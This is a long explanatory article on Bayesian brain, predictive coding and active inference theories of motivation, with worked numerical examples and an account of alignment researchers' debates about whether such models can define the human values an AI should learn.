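# Bayesian brain models and computational accounts of human values as a basis for AI alignment

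## The Bayesian brain and the problem of learning human values

The Bayesian brain is the idea, in neuroscience and cognitive science, that the brain handles uncertainty roughly as a statistician would. It forms expectations, compares them with sensory input, and revises them according to how reliable each is. The idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist who described perception as unconscious inference. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a version of it into a model of the visual cortex, and Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, later extended it to action and then to living things in general. Theories that grew out of this work now cover movement, attention, mental illness and motivation.

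The work on motivation interests researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want. Some of them think this requires knowing what human values are in terms of brain function, so they look to theories of the predictive brain.

### What a value learner has to learn

Value learning is the approach to alignment in which an AI infers what people value and acts on it. Soares argued for it in *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the grounds that a superintelligent machine will act as it was programmed, and its program may poorly match what its programmers meant. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious version, which aims to learn a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) that captures what humans care about. A system that optimised the right utility function could do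 better for people than they can do for themselves, whereas one that imitated people would at best match human performance.

All of this assumes a definition of human values, but Sotala (2016) wrote in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that none of the proposals he knew of gave a satisfactory one. Later definitions differ considerably. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) equates values with systematic preferences, the ones that make people choose consistently. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor and counts as values only those criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) defines a value as a psychological fact, an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it, and accepts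 "desire" as another name for it.

Part of the trouble is that "what she wants" can mean a momentary preference, a reward signal, or a value she endorses on reflection. A momentary preference is whatever a person picks from the available options. Such a choice may reveal little, and Sotala gives the example of a test in which children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so get two. A model that learns preferences from choices would infer that these children prefer fewer treats.

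A reward is the number that, in theories of learning, an organism's own evaluation attaches to an experience and that trains its later behaviour. People choose many things that are not rewarding at all. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She does not enjoy it; she wants to avoid the flu. He writes the value of an outcome as its intrinsic reward plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes that matter:

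V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4. The vaccination is then worth +6 to her, although its own reward r is zero. An AI that infers from her choice that injections are rewarding in themselves has misread her, and it might offer the vaccine to someone already immune, for whom it is worth nothing.

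A person's values can also mean what they endorse on reflection. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. He prefers the cigarette now but would reject it if he knew the facts. Sotala takes a harder case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which an addict desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. It is harder because no missing fact explains the conflict. Most people who speak of aligning an AI with human values mean something closer to endorsed values than to preferences or rewards, but behaviour shows endorsed values the least directly of the three.

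Even a preference can be hard to infer from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method of value learning, infers a reward function from observed behaviour, so it constantly runs into this ambiguity. It also has no behaviour to learn from for outcomes a person has never faced. De Font-Reaulx, for example, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show it. One way to address these problems is to study how the brain produces desires instead of treating the person as a black box.

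### One room, one prediction

A simple example shows the basic calculation in Bayesian brain models. Suppose an animal's brain predicts that a room is at 20 degrees, with a variance (average squared error) of 4. Temperature receptors in the skin then give a reading of 26 degrees, with a variance of 2. What temperature should the animal now believe the room is?

To answer, the brain needs a generative model, an internal model of how hidden causes produce sensory input. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, compares it to a recipe with two parts. The prior gives the probability of each hidden state before any evidence, here a bell curve around 20. The likelihood gives the probability of a reading if the room really has a certain temperature. Bayes' rule combines them:

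p(temperature | reading) = p(reading | temperature) × p(temperature) / p(reading)

With two bell curves the result is simple. The gap between reading and prediction, 26 − 20 = 6, is the prediction error. The belief moves by a fraction of that error, and the fraction depends on the two variances:

new belief = 20 + 4/(4 + 2) × 6 = 24

Precision is the inverse of variance, and it determines how much weight a prediction or a signal should get. The reading has a precision of 1/2 and the prediction a precision of 1/4, so the belief ends up twice as close to the reading as to the prediction. If the receptors had been noisier, the belief would have stayed closer to the prediction of 20.

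A brain would not have to work through the whole formula. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, shows how a few neuron-like units could reach the same answer step by step. In the room, the estimate changes at a rate of

(26 − estimate)/2 − (estimate − 20)/4

At 20 the rate is 3, so the estimate rises. At 24 the reading and the prior pull in opposite directions with a strength of 1 each, so the estimate stops there.

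If the prediction of 20 is fixed, so that no evidence can revise it, its variance in the formula is zero and the weight on the error becomes 0/(0 + 2), which is zero. The belief stays at 20 while the reading is 26, and the animal can remove the error of 6 degrees only by cooling the room. An observer who saw it open a window would say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, because a fixed prediction, or fixed prior, functions as a goal.

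Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, simulated almost exactly this kind of agent. It sits on a line near a heat source, at a temperature of 20, and its generative model falsely assumes that temperatures drift towards 4. At first it cannot move. If its model assigns much higher precision to the senses than to the assumption, its estimate tracks the true temperature. If the two have equal precision, the estimate settles somewhere between the sensed and the desired temperature. Once the agent can move, it travels away from the heat until the reading is 4, which matches the assumption. The program encodes the agent's desire as this expectation and contains nothing labelled "goal".

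It is unclear whether human desires work like this. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it. One prediction cannot serve as both at once, because giving it enough precision to drive action means giving less precision to the evidence that would correct it. Yet people who want a room at 20 degrees usually know when it is at 26. They also correct a reaching movement partway through when something knocks it off course, so they evidently still perceive while they act.

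Defenders of the predictive account have answers. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, assign the role of desire to "first priors", predictions that take priority over others in the brain's hierarchy. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. Yon and colleagues themselves suggest that the account might be repaired with models that predict the future and separate predictions about the world from predictions about one's own actions, but they think this would reintroduce the distinction between belief and desire. The room example shows that a prediction can function as a goal, but not that human goals are predictions.

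### Four claims that are easy to confuse

*Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* notes that researchers often use "the Bayesian brain" and "predictive processing" interchangeably. This hides important differences and can make evidence for a modest claim seem to support a much bolder one.

Under the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the modest one, the brain represents uncertainty and updates its beliefs approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes. Gershman explains this as a claim about consistency, which doesn't specify anyone's prior beliefs or which algorithm or neurons do the updating. The brain need only compute as if it had a generative model, and the step from 20 to 24 degrees requires nothing more. Even this claim is contested, because experimenters have found many departures from Bayes' rule, some of which may come from the shortcuts that any real system has to take.

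Predictive coding proposes that circuits in the cortex form a hierarchy in which predictions pass down and prediction errors pass up, each error weighted by its precision. *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain* describes it as perhaps the most popular of many schemes that might implement Bayesian inference. *Perceptual multistability*, a review by Safavi, Rolland and colleagues (2025), covers a different kind of scheme, based on sampling. A drawing of a wire cube seems to flip between two orientations, and some models explain this by having the brain draw one interpretation after another at random, in proportion to their probability. Someone who accepts such a model can hold that the brain performs Bayesian inference and still reject predictive coding.

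In active inference, an agent also acts to make its sensory input match what it predicts or prefers. In its account of movement, the brain sends down a prediction of how the limb will feel, and reflexes move the limb until the prediction is true. In versions with planning, the agent compares courses of action by their expected free energy, a score that combines distance from preferred outcomes with uncertainty. A neuroscientist could find predictive coding in the visual cortex and still think that choices come from some other mechanism. The extension to action is the part that matters for human values, because the Bayesian brain hypothesis and predictive coding describe what an organism believes, and goals enter the theory only when it covers action.

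The free-energy principle is far wider. Friston's claim is that any system that keeps itself in existence can be described as minimising free energy. Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of the probability of an input. For a fish, finding itself out of water is highly surprising in this sense, whatever the fish may feel about it. An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can calculate a quantity that is never smaller:

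free energy = surprise + distance between the approximate belief and the exact Bayesian one

Under the free energy principle, an organism can revise a belief to bring it closer to the exact Bayesian posterior, or act to bring about less surprising input. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, apply the principle to everything from a process at a single synapse to a whole person. Gershman notes that some proponents regard it as a mathematical principle that no observation could refute, so whether it can be tested is a separate question from whether the brain theories built on it can be.

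Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the next, and accepting a later claim may not commit them to the one before it. According to Friston and Parr, predictive coding follows from the free-energy principle if one assumes that random fluctuations fit a bell curve. Gershman argues that the derivation needs more assumptions, including a hierarchical model, beliefs that factorise into independent parts, and a particular method of optimisation. He concludes that predictive coding is "not a generic consequence" of the principle. In 2013, the philosopher Andy Clark popularised the term "predictive processing" for a position between the two. Friston and Parr say he wanted a name that included action without taking on the principle's broader commitments.

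### Reinforcement learning, the rival vocabulary

Most scientists who model motivation mathematically use the language of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and a value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards. Sotala traces reward functions to evolution. No organism can observe how its actions affect its lifetime number of descendants, so natural selection favours creatures that find certain observable things, such as food, rewarding. Active inference theorists give a similar account of where fixed priors come from.

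In the warm room, a reinforcement learner believes that the temperature is 24 degrees and has a reward function that is highest at 20. Because belief and desire are separate quantities, the difficulty that Yon and colleagues describe does not arise. Reinforcement learning also uses a prediction error, but it is a reward prediction error, the difference between received and expected reward. An animal that expects white walls and finds green ones has a sensory prediction error, but it has no reward prediction error if it doesn't care about the color of the walls.

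Both vocabularies have been used to explain dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In reinforcement learning, bursts of dopamine signal reward prediction errors. Friston and Parr argue that they signal the precision of the brain's inferences about what to do. The two signals are often hard to tell apart, because an unexpected reward tends to raise confidence in the current plan. Friston and Parr point to patients with Parkinson's disease, whose slowed movement improves with dopamine medication before any learning could have taken place. This is hard to explain if dopamine serves only learning, but much less so if it also plays a direct part in motivating action.

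### What alignment researchers hope to get from the brain

One hope is that a theory of the brain will help us work out what to align an AI to. *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, argues that everything needed to specify human value must in some sense be inside human brains, since people cannot even talk about what their brains do not point to. Sotala tries to specify values in this way, proposing that they are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. But the Arbital entry's thesis is that nobody has found a satisfactory algorithm that takes a physical description of the world and returns people's ideal values. A complete description of the smoker's brain would presumably contain both his craving and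 his false belief about his health. As de Font-Reaulx says, whether an AI should then serve the wish he has or the one he would have if he knew better is partly a question for philosophers.

The other hope is that engineers can learn from the brain how to build a system that has values, whatever those values are. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* takes the brain as its model of general intelligence and treats perception, thought and action as approximate Bayesian inference. If human goals are a kind of prediction, a machine built on the same plan could have goals of the same kind. But Friston and Parr acknowledge that predictive coding has not yet been shown to work at scale in machine learning. Even a working design would not determine which values the system has, since a fixed prediction of 40 degrees would drive behaviour just as well as one of 20.

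## Formal theory: writing a preference as a prior belief

An active-inference agent's goals enter the mathematics through its expected free energy, the score by which it compares plans. The score is the sum of two terms, and the agent favours the plan with the lowest total:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Its preferences take the form of a probability distribution, the prior preference, which gives a high probability to whatever the agent wants. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each outcome, one divides the predicted probability by the preferred probability and takes the logarithm. Then one averages the logarithms, weighting each outcome by its predicted probability:

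risk = Σ predicted(o) × ln[predicted(o) / preferred(o)]

The sum is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Ambiguity is how uncertain an agent would still be about what it will observe if it knew the true state of the world. Suppose an animal forages at dusk, when a berry bush is equally likely to look full or bare, whatever is on it. The ambiguity of foraging at dusk is ln 2, or about 0.69. By day, a full bush always looks full and a bare one always looks bare, so the ambiguity is zero. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the ambiguity term draws a simulated agent towards food locations because it can best find out the state of its environment there.

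Expected free energy is easily confused with the free energy that an organism reduces when it perceives. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), the two look alike but are different kinds of quantity, since free energy scores a belief about the world and expected free energy scores a course of action. Definitions of expected free energy also vary slightly, with some papers defining preferences over hidden states and others over observations. The choice makes no difference when observations reveal the state.

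If preferences attach to observations, one can write the same score in another way, as *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows:

expected free energy = −(expected log-preference) − (expected information gain)

Expected log-preference is the logarithm of an outcome's probability under the agent's preferences, averaged over the outcomes the agent predicts. Information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. An agent that minimises the score therefore seeks both preferred outcomes and information.

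Proponents count this built-in curiosity as an advantage over theories that maximise utility. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, disputes one of their main examples, in which an agent has two moves in a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, and the agent cannot leave an arm once it has entered. It can use its first move to look at a cue that shows which arm is which. Proponents reported that a utility maximiser does badly here because it places no value on information. But guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 and looking first is worth 1, so a utility maximiser that plans both moves also goes to the cue. Ordinary decision theory already assigns value to information that helps an agent get what it wants, and expected free energy also assigns value to information that has no other use.

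### Matching a preference and maximising it

Consider an animal that can always tell whether it has eaten, so that ambiguity is zero and only risk counts. Its prior preference is 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being hungry. One plan feeds it for certain, another with a probability of 80 per cent and a third with a probability of 50 per cent. The risk of the 80 per cent plan is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444

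The guaranteed meal has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The agent therefore ranks an 80 per cent chance of food above a guaranteed meal. If it ranked plans by expected log-preference instead, it would rank the guaranteed meal higher.

| Chance of food | Risk (preference 0.9) | Expected log-preference (0.9) | Risk (preference 0.999) | Expected log-preference (0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
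| 80% | 0.044 | −0.545 | 0.882 | −1.382 |
| 50% | 0.511 | −1.204 | 2.761 | −3.454 |

(Low risk is good, and so is a high expected log-preference, which here means one closer to zero.)

The animal behaves this way because it is trying to reproduce the distribution 0.9 to 0.1, so its ideal plan would leave it hungry one time in ten. In the second version of the formula, the 80 per cent plan gets a credit of 0.500 for information gain, because the animal doesn't know beforehand whether it will eat and will find out. The guaranteed meal gets no credit because the animal already knows it will eat.

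Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, draw a general distinction between the two rules. An "evidence" objective maximises expected log-preference, and a "divergence" objective matches the preferred distribution. In a numerical example, they gave an agent a desired distribution with two humps, centred on 1 and 4. The agent's predicted future narrowed to a sharp spike at the highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced both humps almost perfectly under the divergence objective. A divergence objective rewards the agent for keeping its future as varied as its preferences allow, which Millidge and colleagues identify as the source of information-seeking.

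Millidge and colleagues also suggest that divergence minimisation may explain an oddity in human choice. When one option wins 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often pick the poorer option in about a tenth of the rounds. This matching wins only 82 per cent of rounds, while always choosing the better option would win 90 per cent. An agent that minimises a divergence also matches, and they argue that its extra exploration could help in a changing world. This is suggestive, but people who match might simply be looking for a pattern in the sequence. A number like 0.9 can also mean either how strongly someone wants an outcome or how often they want it. In the risk term it always means how often, which would lead to the strange conclusion that a hungry person wants to miss one meal in ten.

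The problem shrinks as the preference concentrates on the best outcome. With a preference of 0.999 for being fed, both rules put the guaranteed meal first and the 50 per cent plan last. A plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of food would still have zero risk and rank just above the guaranteed meal, so the rules agree completely only in the limit where all the preference falls on the best outcome. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove a version of this for agents that plan several steps ahead: active inference maximises reward if the preferred distribution covers only the sequences of states that yield the most reward. Even in that limit, the standard algorithm can guarantee reward-maximising choices only when it plans a single step ahead. For longer plans the agent has to work backwards from the end, deciding what it would do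 in each situation that might arise, as a more recent variant called "sophisticated inference" does.

### Turning a utility function into a prior

Anyone who has a utility function can turn it into a prior preference with one formula:

preferred probability of o = exp(utility of o) / sum of exp(utility) over all outcomes

If being fed has a utility of 2.2 and being hungry a utility of 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives preferred probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. Taking the logarithms of these probabilities recovers the utilities up to an added constant, so an agent that maximises expected log-preference makes the same choices as one that maximises expected utility.

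In expected utility theory, multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes no choice, but in active inference it can change the choice of an agent that minimises risk. Multiplying the animal's utilities by about 3.1 still ranks food over hunger, but it raises the preferred probability from 0.9 to 0.999, and the animal switches to the guaranteed meal. The formula therefore needs to specify the scale of the utilities.

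Kuhn gives one reason for using an exponential. Suppose an agent starts with default probabilities for the outcomes and maximises expected utility minus a penalty for moving away from those defaults, which reflects its limited ability to deliberate. Its best option is to multiply each default probability by exp(β × utility) and rescale, where β is larger when the penalty is smaller. If the agent then adopts the result as its preferred distribution and can observe everything in its world, it acts as an active-inference agent would. When some of the world is hidden, the two scores differ by an entropy term.

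Kuhn's example of a paraglider shows what can be lost when a preference is written as a prior belief. She can try one of two mountains. The first is 1 km high, and she reaches the top with a probability of 0.6. The second is 1.5 km high, and she reaches the top with a probability of 0.4. If she fails on either, she ends up in a chasm, with a reward of zero. The average height is 0.6 km either way, and the two plans are equally uncertain, so an active-inference agent whose preferences come straight from the heights is indifferent. A cautious person chooses the first mountain, which economists explain with a utility function that rises more and more slowly with height. To reproduce her choice in active inference, the modeller has to put her utilities into the exponential instead of the heights. Kuhn thinks this fits badly with the ambition to derive behaviour from physics, because the personal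 part of the explanation comes from the utilities.

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) identifies another drawback. Models of limited deliberation keep an agent's utilities separate from its prior habits, so either can change without the other. Active inference merges them into one fixed "desired prior". Someone who goes to the canteen at noon out of habit and someone who goes because she loves the food could then have the same prior, although an AI meant to help them should treat them differently.

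### What choices cannot reveal

Writers on active inference sometimes argue that priors and utilities are interchangeable by appealing to the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. The theorem concerns policies that no alternative dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose that carrying an umbrella brings a loss of 1 whatever the weather, wearing a heavy raincoat brings a loss of 2 whatever the weather, and going without either brings a loss of 5 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The umbrella dominates the raincoat, so no sensible person chooses the raincoat. The umbrella is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of rain above 20 per cent, and going without is best for anyone who puts it below. More generally, Wald showed that when there are finitely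 many possible states of the world, any policy that no alternative dominates minimises expected loss under some prior.

The theorem guarantees that, for any undominated policy a person follows, a modeller can find beliefs under which it is optimal. But the modeller has to specify the losses first, and different losses require different beliefs. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella. She may think that rain has a probability of 0.3 and that getting wet would be a loss of 5, or that rain has a probability of 0.15 and getting wet would be a loss of 10. The expected loss from going without the umbrella is 1.5 in both cases, so the theorem gives no way to tell which combination of belief and loss is hers.

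The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation makes this looseness precise. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker built a theory of preference that starts from a person's ranking of events instead of a utility function. The ranking has to satisfy an averaging condition, which Bolker gives in *The Logic of Decision* (1998). If events A and B exclude each other and someone prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them. Such a ranking fits more than one combination of probabilities and values.

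*probability is real and value is complex*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why with a picture. Each event is an arrow from the origin, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its value as the vertical one. The arrow's slope is therefore the event's value, and a person prefers the event whose arrow has the greater slope. Rotating all the arrows anticlockwise by the same angle changes every probability and every value, but it preserves the order of the slopes as long as no arrow swings past the vertical.

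In the essay's example, a traveller must take the left path or the right path and doesn't know which of two worlds she is in. In one world the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. She starts by giving each combination the same probability. A rotation of 30 degrees, followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives these numbers:

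| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path to the city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path to the badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path to the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path to the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, going left has an expected value of 0.25 and going right has −0.25. Afterwards, the values are 0.97 and 0.29. The traveller goes left in both cases, even though after the rotation she thinks the city is much less likely and cares about it much more.

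The second version also has peculiar beliefs. She thinks she is probably in the world with the city if she goes right and probably not if she goes left, as if her choice were evidence about the map. Several readers of the essay found this hard to accept. One preferred to justify probabilities first, by what makes beliefs consistent, which would keep them separate from preferences. The rotation has mathematical limits too. In this example, the probability of reaching the city falls to zero at 45 degrees, and no rotation is possible for someone whose ranking includes both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad events. Some other axioms for decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, rule out the rotation entirely.

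Despite these limits, the main point still holds for anyone who studies values through choices alone, as inverse reinforcement learning does. The traveller's preferences alone can't show which of the two versions is correct, but a scientist who has other evidence about her beliefs, such as her description of the map she has in mind, can reject one of them.

The formalism can therefore represent any goal. An animal with a preference of 0.9 for hunger would act to keep itself hungry, and the mathematics doesn't determine which distribution a human has. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preference distribution, although it determines the agent's goal. They compared four ways of specifying it in a small grid world, but they chose the agent's destination themselves,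 as experimenters do in most such work.

### The dark-room problem

Any theory that living things act to minimise surprise must explain why they don't stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise them but they would die. *The Problems with Prediction* divides this puzzle into three objections. The first is that an agent that minimises surprise should avoid stimulation altogether. The second is that it would never play, explore or seize an opportunity. The third is that the theory can escape the first two objections only by becoming true by definition.

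The usual reply to the first complaint appeals to prior preferences. Surprise is always relative to a model, and an animal's model predicts its internal state, including its glucose and water levels, as well as what it sees and hears. In the dark room those levels drift away from the prediction and the animal feels hungry and thirsty, so staying there is very surprising. Staying is also worse in the food example, where certain hunger has a risk of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, and going out with a 50 per cent chance of food has a risk of 0.51.

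Expected free energy gives the agent another reason to leave, because it credits information gain. In complete darkness every state looks the same, so the agent can learn nothing there. An agent with no strong preferences would go wherever it could learn more. But a strong enough preference for darkness would outweigh the information gain, so this reason also depends on what the agent prefers.

It is harder to explain why people take unexpected opportunities. *The Problems with Prediction* quotes a 2012 challenge from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who asked whether a woman who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unusual for her. A defender can reply that she also has a deeper prior for having enough food and other resources, and that it outweighs her expectation of poverty. But if the deeper prior is an ordinary belief, years of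 hunger should have revised it.

Friston and his collaborators answer by extending the theory to evolution. On their account, natural selection is a kind of Bayesian updating, in which each generation revises a species' "predictions" about its environment and builds them into bodies as well as brains. This explains why experience within one lifetime doesn't overturn a prior for being fed. Andy Clark prefers to let simpler reward-seeking habits drive some behaviour, regulated by the predictive model. If those habits work without reducing surprise, they easily explain why the animal leaves the dark room, but the theory can no longer explain all action by one principle.

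The reply may assume what it was supposed to explain. In the 2012 exchange that gave the problem its name, Christopher Thornton objected that if a theorist may give an agent any model at all, the hypothesis becomes true by definition. Friston accepted part of this, writing that "the tautology here is deliberate" and comparing the principle to adaptive fitness. The theory's use of the word "surprise" adds to the suspicion of circularity. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) explain that the word refers to something both unexpected and undesirable. In this sense, a person is "surprised" to have a body temperature of 35 degrees. If undesirability is part of the definition, the claim that organisms avoid surprise comes close to the claim that they avoid what they don't want.

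Whether a prior explains a choice depends on how the theorist knows the prior. A physiologist can measure the body temperature people maintain, find out how they maintain it, and use the results to predict what they will do in a cold room before anyone tests them in one. That explains their behavior, though the explanation could be stated equally well in terms of set points. If the only evidence for a prior for resources is that people accept winning lottery tickets, the prior just redescribes that choice. Most of the values that interest alignment researchers, such as honesty or loyalty, are much closer to the lottery case, because nobody has measured the prior independently of the choices it is meant to explain.

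### Goals from expected prediction error

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, starts from reinforcement learning and asks how people come up with new goals in the first place. His agent has no fixed reward function. It chooses a state of the world as its goal and gives itself a reward of 1 for being there. As it goes along it estimates the value of its situation, meaning how much of this reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Each step brings a reward prediction error, positive if things are going better than the estimate and negative if they are going worse. When one adds up the errors that the agent can expect, the intermediate terms cancel:

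expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

The agent chooses both its goals and how to reach them to maximize this number. Suppose a child's estimate for a climbing frame is 0.3, but the true value with her best effort is 0.8. The difference of 0.5 makes the frame attractive. A frame she has already mastered, with an estimate and a true value of 0.95, scores zero, as does one she correctly regards as hopeless. A frame she overrates, with an estimate of 0.6 and a true value of 0.2, scores −0.4.

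Gershman's agent seeks positive reward prediction errors, or pleasant surprises, and avoids disappointments. Once the child can reliably reach the top of the frame, the goal loses its appeal and she looks for another. Predictive coding describes a brain that reduces errors, but these are sensory errors, so the two theories do not directly conflict.

Gershman supports the idea with existing findings. In one experiment, pencils hung on a wall, some within easy reach and some so high that children had to jump. Four- and five-year-olds who were told to fetch a pencil mostly took an easy one, while those invited to play a game to get a pencil tended to jump. In a gambling task, people's happiness ratings followed their recent prediction errors. These results fit the theory, but the experiments were not designed to test it, and other accounts of play and mood could also explain them.

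Gershman argues that people avoid information when their estimates are too optimistic, because the expected error is then positive. By his own equation, the expected error is negative. His conclusion still holds, because someone who overrates her prospects can expect bad news and has a reason to put it off. For instance, people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

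Gershman's agent needs no prior preference for food to leave the dark room, since a room it knows completely offers no pleasant surprises. But the pure version of the theory gives the agent no reason to eat a routine meal, which is as good as expected and so has an expected prediction error of zero. Gershman allows for this by mixing in ordinary value, so that an agent with accurate estimates still prefers better outcomes. In his simplest version, though, every goal has the same reward of 1, so food matters no more than any other goal. His examples of human goals include cleaning three office windows in 9.14 seconds and visiting 46,495 pubs, and he calls such goals "essentially arbitrary". The theory may explain why someone who has visited thousands of pubs wants to visit another, but it doesn't explain why people need to eat or care whether their friends do.

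## Conceptual proposals: grounding human values in prediction

Active inference can represent any goal, and Gershman treats most human goals as arbitrary, so neither theory determines what people value. Several alignment researchers have tried to fill this gap by argument, without running experiments, mostly in essays and long discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They drew on existing theories of the brain, everyday experience and sometimes what they had noticed while meditating.

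### Good and bad as control signals

Gordon Worley, who writes about the foundations of alignment, made the boldest of these proposals in 2019. He starts from control systems such as thermostats, which switch heating on or off to reduce the difference between the temperature and a set point. Worley suggests that the brain is, or at least can be modeled as, a hierarchy of such systems, each of which acts to reduce the error in predicting its own input. Some of these predictions change with experience. Others change little or not at all, like a thermostat's set point of 20 degrees, treated as a prediction.

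In his theory, a control system sends a positive signal when its prediction error falls and a negative one when its error rises. If it has too little information for either, it sends a neutral signal. People use the words "good", "bad" and "neutral" for the experience of these signals as they move up the hierarchy. Desire is how it feels when the error is high and the brain expects some event to lower it. Aversion is the same, except that the brain expects the error to fall if the event doesn't happen.

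Worley applies this to ordinary feelings. Familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, and losing them feels bad. People who are hard to predict seem creepy. Mixed feelings arise when some control systems send positive signals and others send negative ones, as might happen when someone leaves their home town for a better job.

Worley wanted an alternative to inferring values from behaviour, and in particular to the work of Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher who was trying to improve on inverse reinforcement learning. Worley objects that this approach treats values as hidden variables to be guessed from outside. He thinks that is dangerous because a very capable AI that optimises a slightly wrong measure of what people want can raise that measure while making their lives worse.

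Worley claims five advantages for his theory. It is simpler, because complex values come from one mechanism repeated many times, whereas behavioural theories need many amendments to fit what people do. It requires little inference, since errors could come only from measuring neurons. It captures a person's internal state directly. It applies to irrational agents as well as rational ones. It is also flexible. Even if the brain doesn't contain control systems of this kind, he expects the general Bayesian picture to be right enough for researchers to carry their work over to a better model.

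The last advantage fits badly with the second and third. Reading values directly from neurons requires the theory to be right in detail, because a scientist would have to find the set points and tell what each one is for. If only the general Bayesian brain hypothesis turns out to be true, the theory explains beliefs but not goals. Worley compares the evidence to that of evolutionary psychology, where plausible stories are easy to invent and hard to check.

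### Surprises that people enjoy

One reader objected that many good things, such as creativity and children, are unpredictable, while many bad things, such as boring routines and solitary confinement, are predictable. The reader asked what would falsify the theory if these examples did not. Worley gave the usual reply to the dark-room problem, which is that some set points are fixed. A prisoner in solitary confinement, for example, presumably has a fixed set point for company that goes unmet. Worley conceded that such explanations border on just-so stories until someone can check them in the brain.

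Abram Demski, an alignment researcher and Worley's most persistent critic, raised curiosity as an objection. Engineers who build reinforcement learners often add a reward for entering states the agent cannot predict, to help it learn. Evolution might well have produced a similar drive, since a creature that dislikes prediction error would explore less than one that likes it, and so learn less.

Worley replied that exploration could come from a control system that monitors the errors of other systems. It would have a set point for how much error to expect, and when life became too predictable it would send a negative signal, which people would feel as restlessness. Demski thought the rest of the brain would override this signal, because one part steering towards error would have to outweigh or outmanoeuvre all the parts steering away from it. He guessed that curiosity depends instead on how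 quickly prediction error is changing. The static on an untuned television is extremely unpredictable, but there is nothing to learn from it, so people don't watch it. Music holds their attention by setting up expectations and then breaking them.

Demski also warned against reading too much into people's fondness for the familiar. Any agent that knows its surroundings well will keep returning to the things it likes, whatever they are, so someone who orders the same curry every Friday may love familiarity or just that curry.

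### Predictions that cannot change

Demski mainly objects that the theory, like active inference, can accommodate any values. It fits both someone who likes a full diary and someone who likes an empty one, given the appropriate set point for each, but it doesn't specify those set points. Demski suggests saying that people minimise "some kind of error", which keeps all of Worley's control machinery and drops only the claim that the set points are predictions.

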